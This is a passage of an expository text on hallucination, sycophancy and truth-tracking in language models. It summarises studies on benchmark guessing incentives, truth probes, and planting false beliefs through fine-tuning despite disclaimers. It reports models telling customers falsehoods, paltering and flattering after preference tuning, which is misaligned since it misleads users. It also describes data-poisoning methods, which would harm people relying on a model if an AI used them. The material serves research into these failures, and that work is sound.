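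Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing when a model finds no convincing answer. According to OpenAI's summary, accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

It is harder to establish how much this incentive explains. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use test scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so they were in a position to know. But they did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often each one guessed. Developers also control their own training rewards, whatever public tests measure, and at least one OpenAI model often declines to answer.

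### Abstention in recent models

That model is GPT-5-mini, which Kalai and colleagues compared with o4-mini, also from OpenAI, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is about the years in which a man named Antonio de Padua María Severino López de Santa Anna y Pérez de Lebrón was vice president. O4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. O4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

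The researchers then told both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini answered almost everything, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its error rate rose much more, from 20.8% to 76.7%. About 43% of its answers before this instruction were right, compared with about 9% of the additional guesses. GPT-5-mini therefore had useful information about which questions it could answer, but whether it used that information depended on the instructions.

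In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues put the same questions to four larger models released in 2025. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and abstains if the two answers disagree. This check would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays. The percentages below are derived from the published scores by subtraction and may be off by a point because of rounding.

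| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check reduced errors in all four models, but each model also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. For the version with no penalty, they changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

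The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, and without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to apply the rule. A better scoring system would therefore need to influence training as well as appear in the prompt.

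Some developers have begun to count errors separately from unanswered questions. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident, a threshold better suited to a quiz than to a question about a drug dose. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Google's announcement of Gemini 3, however, used plain accuracy on SimpleQA as a headline figure.

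The figures for 2026 models come from a weaker source, the blog Live in the Future. It reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The 86% is probably the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-5.5 either got wrong or declined to answer. It cannot be a share of all questions, because the blog also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%. This reading would mean that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. If these figures are right, leading models still differ widely in how willing they are to guess, and accuracy alone would not show it.

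### Ratings that reward agreement

Preference tuning also uses graded answers, but the graders are people who often lack an answer key. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is true will choose based on other things, such as tone, length, confidence, or whether the answer agrees with what the rater already thought. Suppose raters who can't check a claim choose the answer that matches their views 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score such answers slightly higher, and training on those scores can turn the raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model.

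The result is sycophancy, which *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes as excessive agreement or flattery that aims at approval regardless of the facts. Sycophancy is a direct failure to track truth, because the chatbot's answer depends on the user. If a chatbot tells a user who believes a rumour that the rumour is true, and tells a user who doubts the rumour that it is false, one of them hears the right answer only by luck.

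Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the general point in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026). He calls chatbots "plausibility engines" because developers optimise them for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, and he thinks optimising for anything other than truth makes them less truthful. This is too strong as a general rule. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites several studies in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which raters have a fair chance of recognising.

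Models also don't always back down when challenged. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged what they took to be mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model tried to persuade them, partly through flattery. The consultants could tell little from its polite tone about whether it was right.

### The "Machine Bullshit" experiments

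Liang and colleagues studied how preference tuning affects truthfulness when the rater can't check the answer. They used 1,200 scenarios from a simulated shop in which an AI assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer asks for a particular feature but can see only the prices. The researchers made three versions of each scenario, for a total of 3,600. In one, the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, in another it knew that the product lacked it, and in the third it had no information.

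The study compared two small Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
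| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three situations were equally common, we can calculate how often the assistant had information that the product had the feature when it said "yes". The share fell from about 73% before the training to 39% afterwards, not far above the 33% it would be if the assistant always said "yes". Yet satisfaction rose, and more than 80% of the responses now received the top rating.

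The assistant might have become worse at working out what was true, or it might have stopped reporting it. To separate these, Liang and colleagues designed a Bullshit Index, based on Harry Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth. For each statement they measure the model's belief $p$, between 0 and 1, by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gives to the answer "true". They also record its claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is

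$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}|, \qquad r_{pb} = \frac{\mu_{p,y=1}-\mu_{p,y=0}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_{p,y=1}$ is the average belief in the statements it asserts, $\mu_{p,y=0}$ is the average belief in those it denies, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it asserts. The quantity $r_{pb}$ is an ordinary correlation between a number and a yes-or-no variable.

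Suppose a model believes four statements to degrees 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and third instead, the correlation falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. A consistent liar, who denies the first two and asserts the others, has a correlation of −0.99 and also an index of 0.01. This fits Frankfurt's view that liars pay attention to the truth, but it means that a low index doesn't prove honesty. A model that asserts everything is the extreme case of the salesman the index was meant to detect, but the formula has no value for it because there are no denials to compare.

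After the preference training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model did not become much more confused about the truth, but became less committed to reporting it. They measured belief by asking the same model a differently worded question, so the measure is only indirect evidence of what the model represents internally. Still, the facts were in the assistant's prompt, and the model had often reported them correctly before. A chatbot that reads web pages may therefore fail to pass on good information in its prompt if training has rewarded a more pleasing answer.

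The experiment shows that preference tuning can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in commercial chatbots. The models were small, and the researchers set up a conflict between being honest and pleasing the customer. They also counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", claims without evidence, and paltering, which means saying something true to mislead. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% and claims without evidence by 55.6%. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 different kinds of assistant, all four rose by about 8% to 10%.

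Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, did the most damage. After the training, its estimated harm to the customer's purchase nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. When a fund manager mentions strong past returns and leaves out the risks, every sentence would pass a fact-check, so checking claims one at a time would miss some of the worst answers.

The figures for the four kinds of language come from labels assigned by another AI model, o3-mini. People who did the same labelling barely agreed with each other, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. o3-mini matched the majority of the human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the raters agreed. The false claims about products are firmer evidence, because the researchers had set the facts in advance.

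Treating weasel words as a fault is also in tension with the advice to reward uncertainty. Liang and colleagues count phrases such as "may help" and "in some cases" as a way of avoiding a firm statement, and they found such phrases in 91% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of questions about conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues want models to hedge when they are unsure, and a model can use the same phrases to do that. To tell honest hedging from evasion, a grader has to know how confident the model was and whether its hedged claims are wrong more often than its firm ones.

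## Whether models learn truth from text that mixes right and wrong answers

The minimum error rate proved by Kalai and colleagues applies even when every sentence in the training text is true. Real training text also contains falsehoods, often about the same things as the true statements. If the text gives a right and a wrong answer to a question equally often, a model might reproduce both equally often, or it might favour the right one because true text is often more regular. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. His paper is a single-author preprint, and in the fourth version he withdraws several claims he made in the first.

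### Krestnikov's experiment

The main corpus had 5,000 problems, and each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem asks for the simplest form of 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and leads to the answer 2x + 5. Krestnikov calls errors of this second kind coherent.

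Comparing the probability a trained model assigns to the right solution with the probability it assigns to one wrong solution exaggerates its preference for the right one when errors can take many forms. Suppose half the solutions in the training text were right, the other half were split equally among ten different errors, and the model learned only these frequencies. It would assign 50% to the right solution and 5% to each wrong one. The right solution would be ten times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the model has no preference for right over wrong.

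Krestnikov's corrected measure therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that his program could have generated:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_k P(\text{error}_k)}$$

The model in the example scores 50 / (50 + 50), or exactly 50%, so only a higher score indicates a preference.

At 86 million parameters, the right solution scored higher than a single random error in 87.4% of comparisons and held 77.6% of their combined probability. Against all possible errors, its share was 59.0% (±0.8 points). The model preferred right answers, but the two measures that use a single error overstate that preference three- to fourfold.

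Smaller models showed no preference on this corpus, with shares of 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%. A low share can also come from poor arithmetic, because a model that can't do the sum spreads its probability over many wrong answers. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1% even though its training text contained no errors. On a second corpus, where each problem came with a right solution or a wrong one but not both, models with 12 million or more parameters showed the preference, which reached 59.4% at 86 million.

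The right solution had no advantage over a coherent false rule at any model size. On the main corpus, models preferred it in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to differences in length between the solutions. Their preference depended on how frequent each solution was. When false solutions outnumbered right ones by 60 to 40, models preferred the false one in 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20 they preferred it in 90%. The one exception was a separate corpus with a single false rule that was built differently, where models with 86 million parameters preferred the right answer in 55.6% of comparisons. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule make the difference.

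### Errors that a model can predict

A coherent rule makes the wrong answer predictable. To study predictability by itself, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on text in which the last digit of one factor determined how far a wrong product was off. If that factor ended in 7, for example, the product might always be 12 too high, so 34 × 27 would be 930 instead of 918. Other models learned from text in which the errors were random or followed a calculation that proved too hard for them to learn. The table shows the share of probability the models put on the right answer.

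| How the training text chose its wrong answers | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one coherent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By a calculation the models failed to learn | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| No wrong answers | 97.2% | 99.0% |

A fixed pattern lowered the share only if the model could learn it. Even with a share below 50%, the right answer could still be more likely than the false one. At 474 million parameters, the right answer had about 65% of the probability split between it and the wrong answer that the digit selected. This implies that roughly a quarter of the total probability was on the selected wrong answer and a third on other errors. The models may have moved partly towards the false pattern, or they may just have been less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov's saved data can't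 show which.

Krestnikov no longer claims to have demonstrated the explanation his paper's title refers to, which is that training favours compression, or whatever takes the least information to store. One rule of algebra would take less than many separate slips. If so, the right answer should gain as the false rules get more complicated. When Krestnikov raised the number of false rules from one to ten, the right answer beat a single error more often, in up to 90.1% of comparisons, but its share against all the errors fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The apparent support had come from splitting the errors into more forms, and he now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments.

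These models are tiny by commercial standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Mathematics is also unusual because a program can list the possible errors. Tests on ordinary text give partial support. When he swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs using one consistent scheme, the models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that GPT-2 models trained on web text with less systematic errors added predicted clean text only slightly worse than models trained on the clean text alone. That test measured how well a model predicts text, not whether its statements are true.

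Typing errors and misremembered dates resemble Krestnikov's random slips, while popular myths and propaganda campaigns resemble the false rule because they repeat the same claim. However, a false claim about the world usually conflicts with other things people have written. A false account of an election, for instance, conflicts with local results, court rulings and photographs. The false algebra in the main experiment didn't have to agree with anything outside its own solution. A variant with chained verification steps raised the right answer's win rate against coherent errors, but Krestnikov didn't compute the corrected share for it.

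### Why prediction might require information about truth

A model that repeats two conflicting answers could still have internal information about which one is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training on next-word prediction would produce such information because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second.

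They tested this idea on a one-layer model trained on pairs of facts, such as a country's capital followed by a politician's nationality. With probability ρ, both facts in a pair were right. Otherwise, the researchers replaced both answers at random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of pair it is processing reduces its average loss on the second. When there are very many possible answers, the saving in bits is

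$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is 1 bit if half of the pairs are true and 0.72 bits if 80% are. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only later began to separate true pairs from false ones internally. It did this by comparing the answer in the text with the answer it had stored. When the two matched, they partly cancelled out inside the model, and a later rescaling step then made the model predict the second fact more confidently.

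In this experiment, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training text, so a myth repeated more often than its correction would count as true. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also limited. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting never took place also counts as certain-false.

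### How researchers train and test a probe

Researchers look for such information in larger models with probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for example, gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. As the model processes a statement, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers recorded the activations at the final full stop and used 70% of the statements to fit a probe for each layer:

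$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one statement and $\mu$ is the average of $h$ over the training statements. Fitting the probe means finding the weights $w$ that best separate the true statements from the false ones. These weights define a direction in activation space that researchers call a truth direction.

They then tested the probe on the remaining 30% and on other kinds of statement. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and giving every true statement a higher value than every false one gives 1. A score of 0 means that the probe separates the statements perfectly but gives the false ones the higher values.

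In 2023 and 2024, Azaria and Mitchell, Burns and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark reported probes that separated true statements from false ones. But a probe may score well on one set of statements only because it detects some other property that the true statements share.

### Negation, counting and unfamiliar wording

Poulis and colleagues found an example of this in layers 4 to 10, where probes were almost perfect on plain statements about cities but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. The probes classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A natural explanation is that they had learned whether the city and the country belong together, which predicts truth only in sentences without "not". Levinstein and Herrmann had found the same failure in earlier probes. In Poulis and colleagues' study, the failure disappeared in the middle layers, where a probe trained only on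 plain statements also classified negated ones correctly. A study of a single layer could therefore have concluded either that probes handle negation or that they don't.

Some probes worked on subjects very different from the ones they were trained on. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, which shared vocabulary can hardly explain. The probes did much worse when checking a statement took several steps. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities, even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.82. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The model may not compute whether such a statement is true while processing it, or it may store the result in a form that a linear probe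 can't detect.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the wording of true and false statements. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from Star Wars, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe for each version, so a low score meant that the model's activations separated true and false statements less clearly, not just that an old probe had failed to transfer. They measured how unfamiliar the wording was using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the model's average loss per token.

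On simple statements in their original wording, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as the statements' perplexity rose, and it fell just as fast on questions that the model could answer correctly. Other models showed the same pattern, but Llama 3.1 70B declined the most and Gemma-3 4B hardly at all, so larger models can have the problem too. Translation lowered the scores sharply even though it didn't raise perplexity. Negation didn't lower the scores when the probe had trained on negated statements, which suggests that the activations already contained the information and earlier probes had failed to detect it.

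Few people write in Yoda's word order or add random punctuation, so the problem may be smaller for ordinary users than these results suggest. The results still show that a model's internal signal can depend on a claim's phrasing as well as its truth.

### The truthfulness spectrum

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others. The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

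The researchers collected such lies by first asking the model science and mathematics questions. They then repeated each question with a message from a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate from Berkeley, and suggested an answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted this as a lie. The comparison cases were ones where the user had the same biography and suggested a different answer to the same question, but the model kept its original answer.

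A probe trained on all the kinds of statement, including sycophantic ones, did well on every kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some directions that separate true from false in general and others that work only for one or a few kinds of statement. A probe trained on one kind picks up a mixture of these directions, which may or may not work on other kinds. A lie detector trained on geography could therefore miss sycophantic lies, though adding examples of them to its training data would have been enough to fix this.

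*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, and uses this to explain why probes fail to transfer. Ying and colleagues had already questioned how much can be learned from such angles. The ordinary measure of angle treats all 8,192 dimensions of the 70B model's activations alike, but their data varied along fewer than 100. A measure that gives more weight to the dimensions along which the data varied accounted for 98% of the differences in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Two directions can therefore be nearly at right angles by the ordinary measure and still separate true from false in much the same way.

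Post-training seems to be part of why probes miss sycophancy. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. The chat version still had information that distinguished its sycophantic answers from its honest ones, but in a form less like its representation of other falsehoods.

### Signals that do not control the answer

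A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

Ying and colleagues tested Llama-8B on factual questions while shifting its activations. Shifting them along directions specific to one kind of statement raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. Shifting them along the general truth direction, which is the best one for detecting falsehoods across all kinds of statements, lowered the odds by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which may have made it a poor tool for factual questions.

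Sometimes a model's output probabilities contain information about the right answer that its answers don't show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated the valid from the invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.89, because "yes" was always more probable than "no", but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Subtracting a fixed amount from that margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt.

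In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the probe scored 0.989 and the output probabilities 0.980, so a probe could add little. Villuri and colleagues argue that the output probabilities already contain much of what others have called hidden knowledge.

That can't explain all of the evidence. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. It then compared how often a probe and the models' output probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The probe did 40% better on average, with gains ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in its 1,000 attempts.

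A badly placed threshold would not produce this gap, because subtracting a fixed amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Villuri and colleagues raise another concern about studies in which models write their own answers. In their own such study, ten visible text features, including length and format, predicted correctness as well as a probe did, mainly because the models' wrong answers were often fragments. The answers to Gekhman's questions are short names, so visible features may matter less there.

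Pretraining can also teach a model to express uncertainty in the wrong places. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a model trained only to predict classical Chinese text. Its perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, so it had information that distinguished them. Yet it expressed uncertainty more often on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't. Expressions of uncertainty are often a rhetorical convention in classical Chinese, and the model had learned where writers tend to place them.

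### Whether models fail to track truth

According to the argument from training, a system trained to produce likely text and satisfying answers does not track truth. Probe results contradict one strong reason for believing this, namely that such training leaves a model with no information about what is true. They also count against Mácha's claim that truth cannot constrain what a model generates because the model has no internal representation of it. A probe trained on sums could hardly separate true statements about cities from false ones if the model's activations contained nothing related to truth in general.

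A system tracks the truth only if its answers depend on the facts. Probes don't test this directly, because they compare true and false statements while the facts stay the same. Krestnikov's experiments come closer because they vary the evidence. When errors were random, the larger models leaned towards the answers that followed a rule, which in mathematics are the right ones. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the models didn't favour the right answers. If the false rule had been correct and the correct rule false, the training text, split evenly between the two rules, would have contained the same solutions, and the model would have given the same answers.

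The inference is right for that kind of disagreement, at least in Krestnikov's small models. When a model learns two accounts that are equally common and equally consistent, neither frequency nor consistency can identify the true one. That takes other evidence, such as facts that contradict one of the accounts or a sign of which documents are reliable.

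## Training documents marked as false

In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues reported in *Negation Neglect* that even an explicit note that a document is false has very little effect when a language model trains on the document. They fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a smaller set of text) on invented stories with long warnings that everything in them was false. Afterwards, the models answered questions as if the stories were true.

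### The Ed Sheeran experiment

The researchers made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated varied documents that described it as true. They added several sentences to the beginning and end of every document, saying that the content was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. In a stricter version, they also put a reminder before and after each sentence that mentioned the claim.

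The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, on each claim, then asked it 50 questions of four kinds about the claim. Some were meant to catch a model that was only repeating what it had read. The "belief rate" is the share of answers that treated the claim as true. It measures only what the model says, whether or not models have beliefs.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
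|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2.5% |
| Training on the documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on the documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true facts | 39.9% |
| The documents with warnings in its prompt, without training | 15.3% |

Training without warnings raised the belief rate by about 90 points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by less than four points. The stricter version with repeated reminders gave similar results. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The researchers tried four other kinds of label on the smaller model, such as a note that the story was fiction or that the claim had a 3% chance of being true. The belief rate rose from 12% to above 97% with each of the four.

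### Why the same model rejects the claim in its prompt

When the document is in the prompt, the warning that it is false is also there as the model answers. Text that calls a story fabricated is likely to be followed by a denial of the story.

During training, the model only has to predict the document's next word. If the document says that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres, "Sheeran" is the right prediction whether or not a warning at the top marks the document as false. Training therefore strengthens the link between the race and the singer, and the warning is absent when a user later asks who won.

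This can't be the whole explanation, because a model could learn that a hoax about Sheeran exists and predict the documents just as well. Mayne and colleagues showed that this is possible, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained the smaller Qwen model on the flagged documents together with 150 questions about the eruption, with answers that denied it. The model learned to predict the documents while continuing to deny the eruption. Its average loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same loss it reached when trained without the denials.

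When the researchers then removed the denials and continued training on the documents alone, the belief rate quickly rose. They conclude that training favours solutions in which the claim is true, and that a model which has learned to reject the claim is unstable under further training. They do not explain where this bias comes from.

In a short trial not included in the paper, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model to write the whole document as its reply. They did not train it to predict the paragraph itself. The belief rate did not rise. A likely reason is that the model could take the claim from the message, so storing it in the parameters would not have reduced the loss.

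### Denials inside the sentence

When the documents themselves described the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief rates fell to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested this way. In these documents, the denial is part of the text that the model learns to produce, and no sentence states that Sheeran won.

The 7% came from a claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, works as a dentist. After training on many sentences that said he was not a dentist, the model denied the claim in open questions but still tended to write "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. The researchers suspected that the model had only learned to associate the name with the job. When they stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

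Corrections had an intermediate effect. Documents that named the real winner, Noah Lyles, gave the model a competing answer to learn. The average belief rate with corrections was 39.9%, and it stayed highest for the more plausible claims.

### Disclaimers and plausibility

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already found that disclaimers often fail. They planted 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, by training it on 40,000 invented documents per claim and as many ordinary web pages. Some claims were conceivable, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were technical errors that a non-specialist might miss, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most egregious contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

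One disclaimer stated that the document had been placed in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer one identified the false parts. Both weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. The models could easily recognise that the documents were false when asked to assess them, so poor reading doesn't explain why they still believed the claims.

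The Sheeran story is implausible, yet warnings barely affected the average in Mayne and colleagues' experiments. Their procedure was a modified version of Slocum and colleagues', with changes they believe instill claims more firmly, which may explain the difference. Training may also overwrite the result of one race more easily than a law of physics, because the law affects much else that the model has learned.

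One instruction did prevent belief in every category. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations whose system prompt contained the false story, labelled it false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the system prompt, the model no longer asserted the story. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The result also fits the idea that a model doesn't store what it can take from the prompt. However, the longer disclaimer also summarised the false story, and it didn't help. The model may have been trained to predict that summary too, which would have required learning the story.

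Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the sources seemed by rewriting the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented but believable, or missing. This made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change lowered belief.

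### How far the false claims spread

A model could repeat a false claim when questioned and otherwise ignore it. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by giving models tasks in which the claim mattered. For example, a model trained on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write the code for a smart oven. Models generally used the planted claims, except for the most egregious ones, and defended them in a four-turn debate with another model. A probe trained on ordinary facts also tended to classify the planted claims as true and the real facts as false. A probe designed to find planted claims could detect most of them, but missed the most plausible ones.

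In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a much larger gap between models' answers and their actions. They trained eight models on false facts about capital cities and tested them in a card game in which a fixed rule turns factual answers into moves. Asked directly, the models chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on true documents. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, using many kinds of document made models apply a claim more widely but had little effect on their answers to direct questions. A belief rate based only on direct questions may therefore overstate how much a false document has changed the model.

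Tian and Rizoiu also found the reverse when they trained models on misleading Facebook posts that inflated the number of arrests over the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models stopped giving the number but still stated that people had been arrested for arson, which a check of the number alone would have missed.

### Two news sources of different reliability

Earlier experiments had shown that training can teach a model to favour one source over another. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had two conflicting descriptions, one attributed to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unsourced description that agreed with one of the two. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots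 did.

When TechNews had been right about all 40 chatbots, the model gave TechNews's description of other chatbots 98% of the time. It did so 100% of the time when TechNews had been right in 90% of cases, 92% when TechNews had been right in 75%, and 60% when the two sources were equally reliable. Without other evidence, the best policy is to always follow the source that is right 75% of the time when the two disagree, so 92% is close to the best result.

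In the test, the model only had to give the description. Early attempts to see whether it would also behave like the chatbot the reliable source described were inconclusive.

### Tags that predict the answers

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) used sources that a model could not recognise by name. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

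In the first stage, the text contained definitions of aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition carried one of two tags, which were random six-character strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, so the answers about "xyz" were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the second tag always disagreed with the answers, so if "abc" was defined as Socrates, the answers about "abc" were false of Socrates.

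The second stage contained only new definitions, some with each tag. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were random, so the model could have learned the difference between them only from the first stage. It had learned to predict both groups of definitions equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag.

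The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it grew as the tags predicted the answers better. When the tags were imperfect but still strongly informative, wrong definitions from the usually reliable source influenced the model more than right definitions from the usually unreliable one.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages into one, but they could not explain the original result. The experiment shows that the tags changed how the model learned, but this result suggests that "trust" may be too simple a description of the change.

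### Training with web addresses attached

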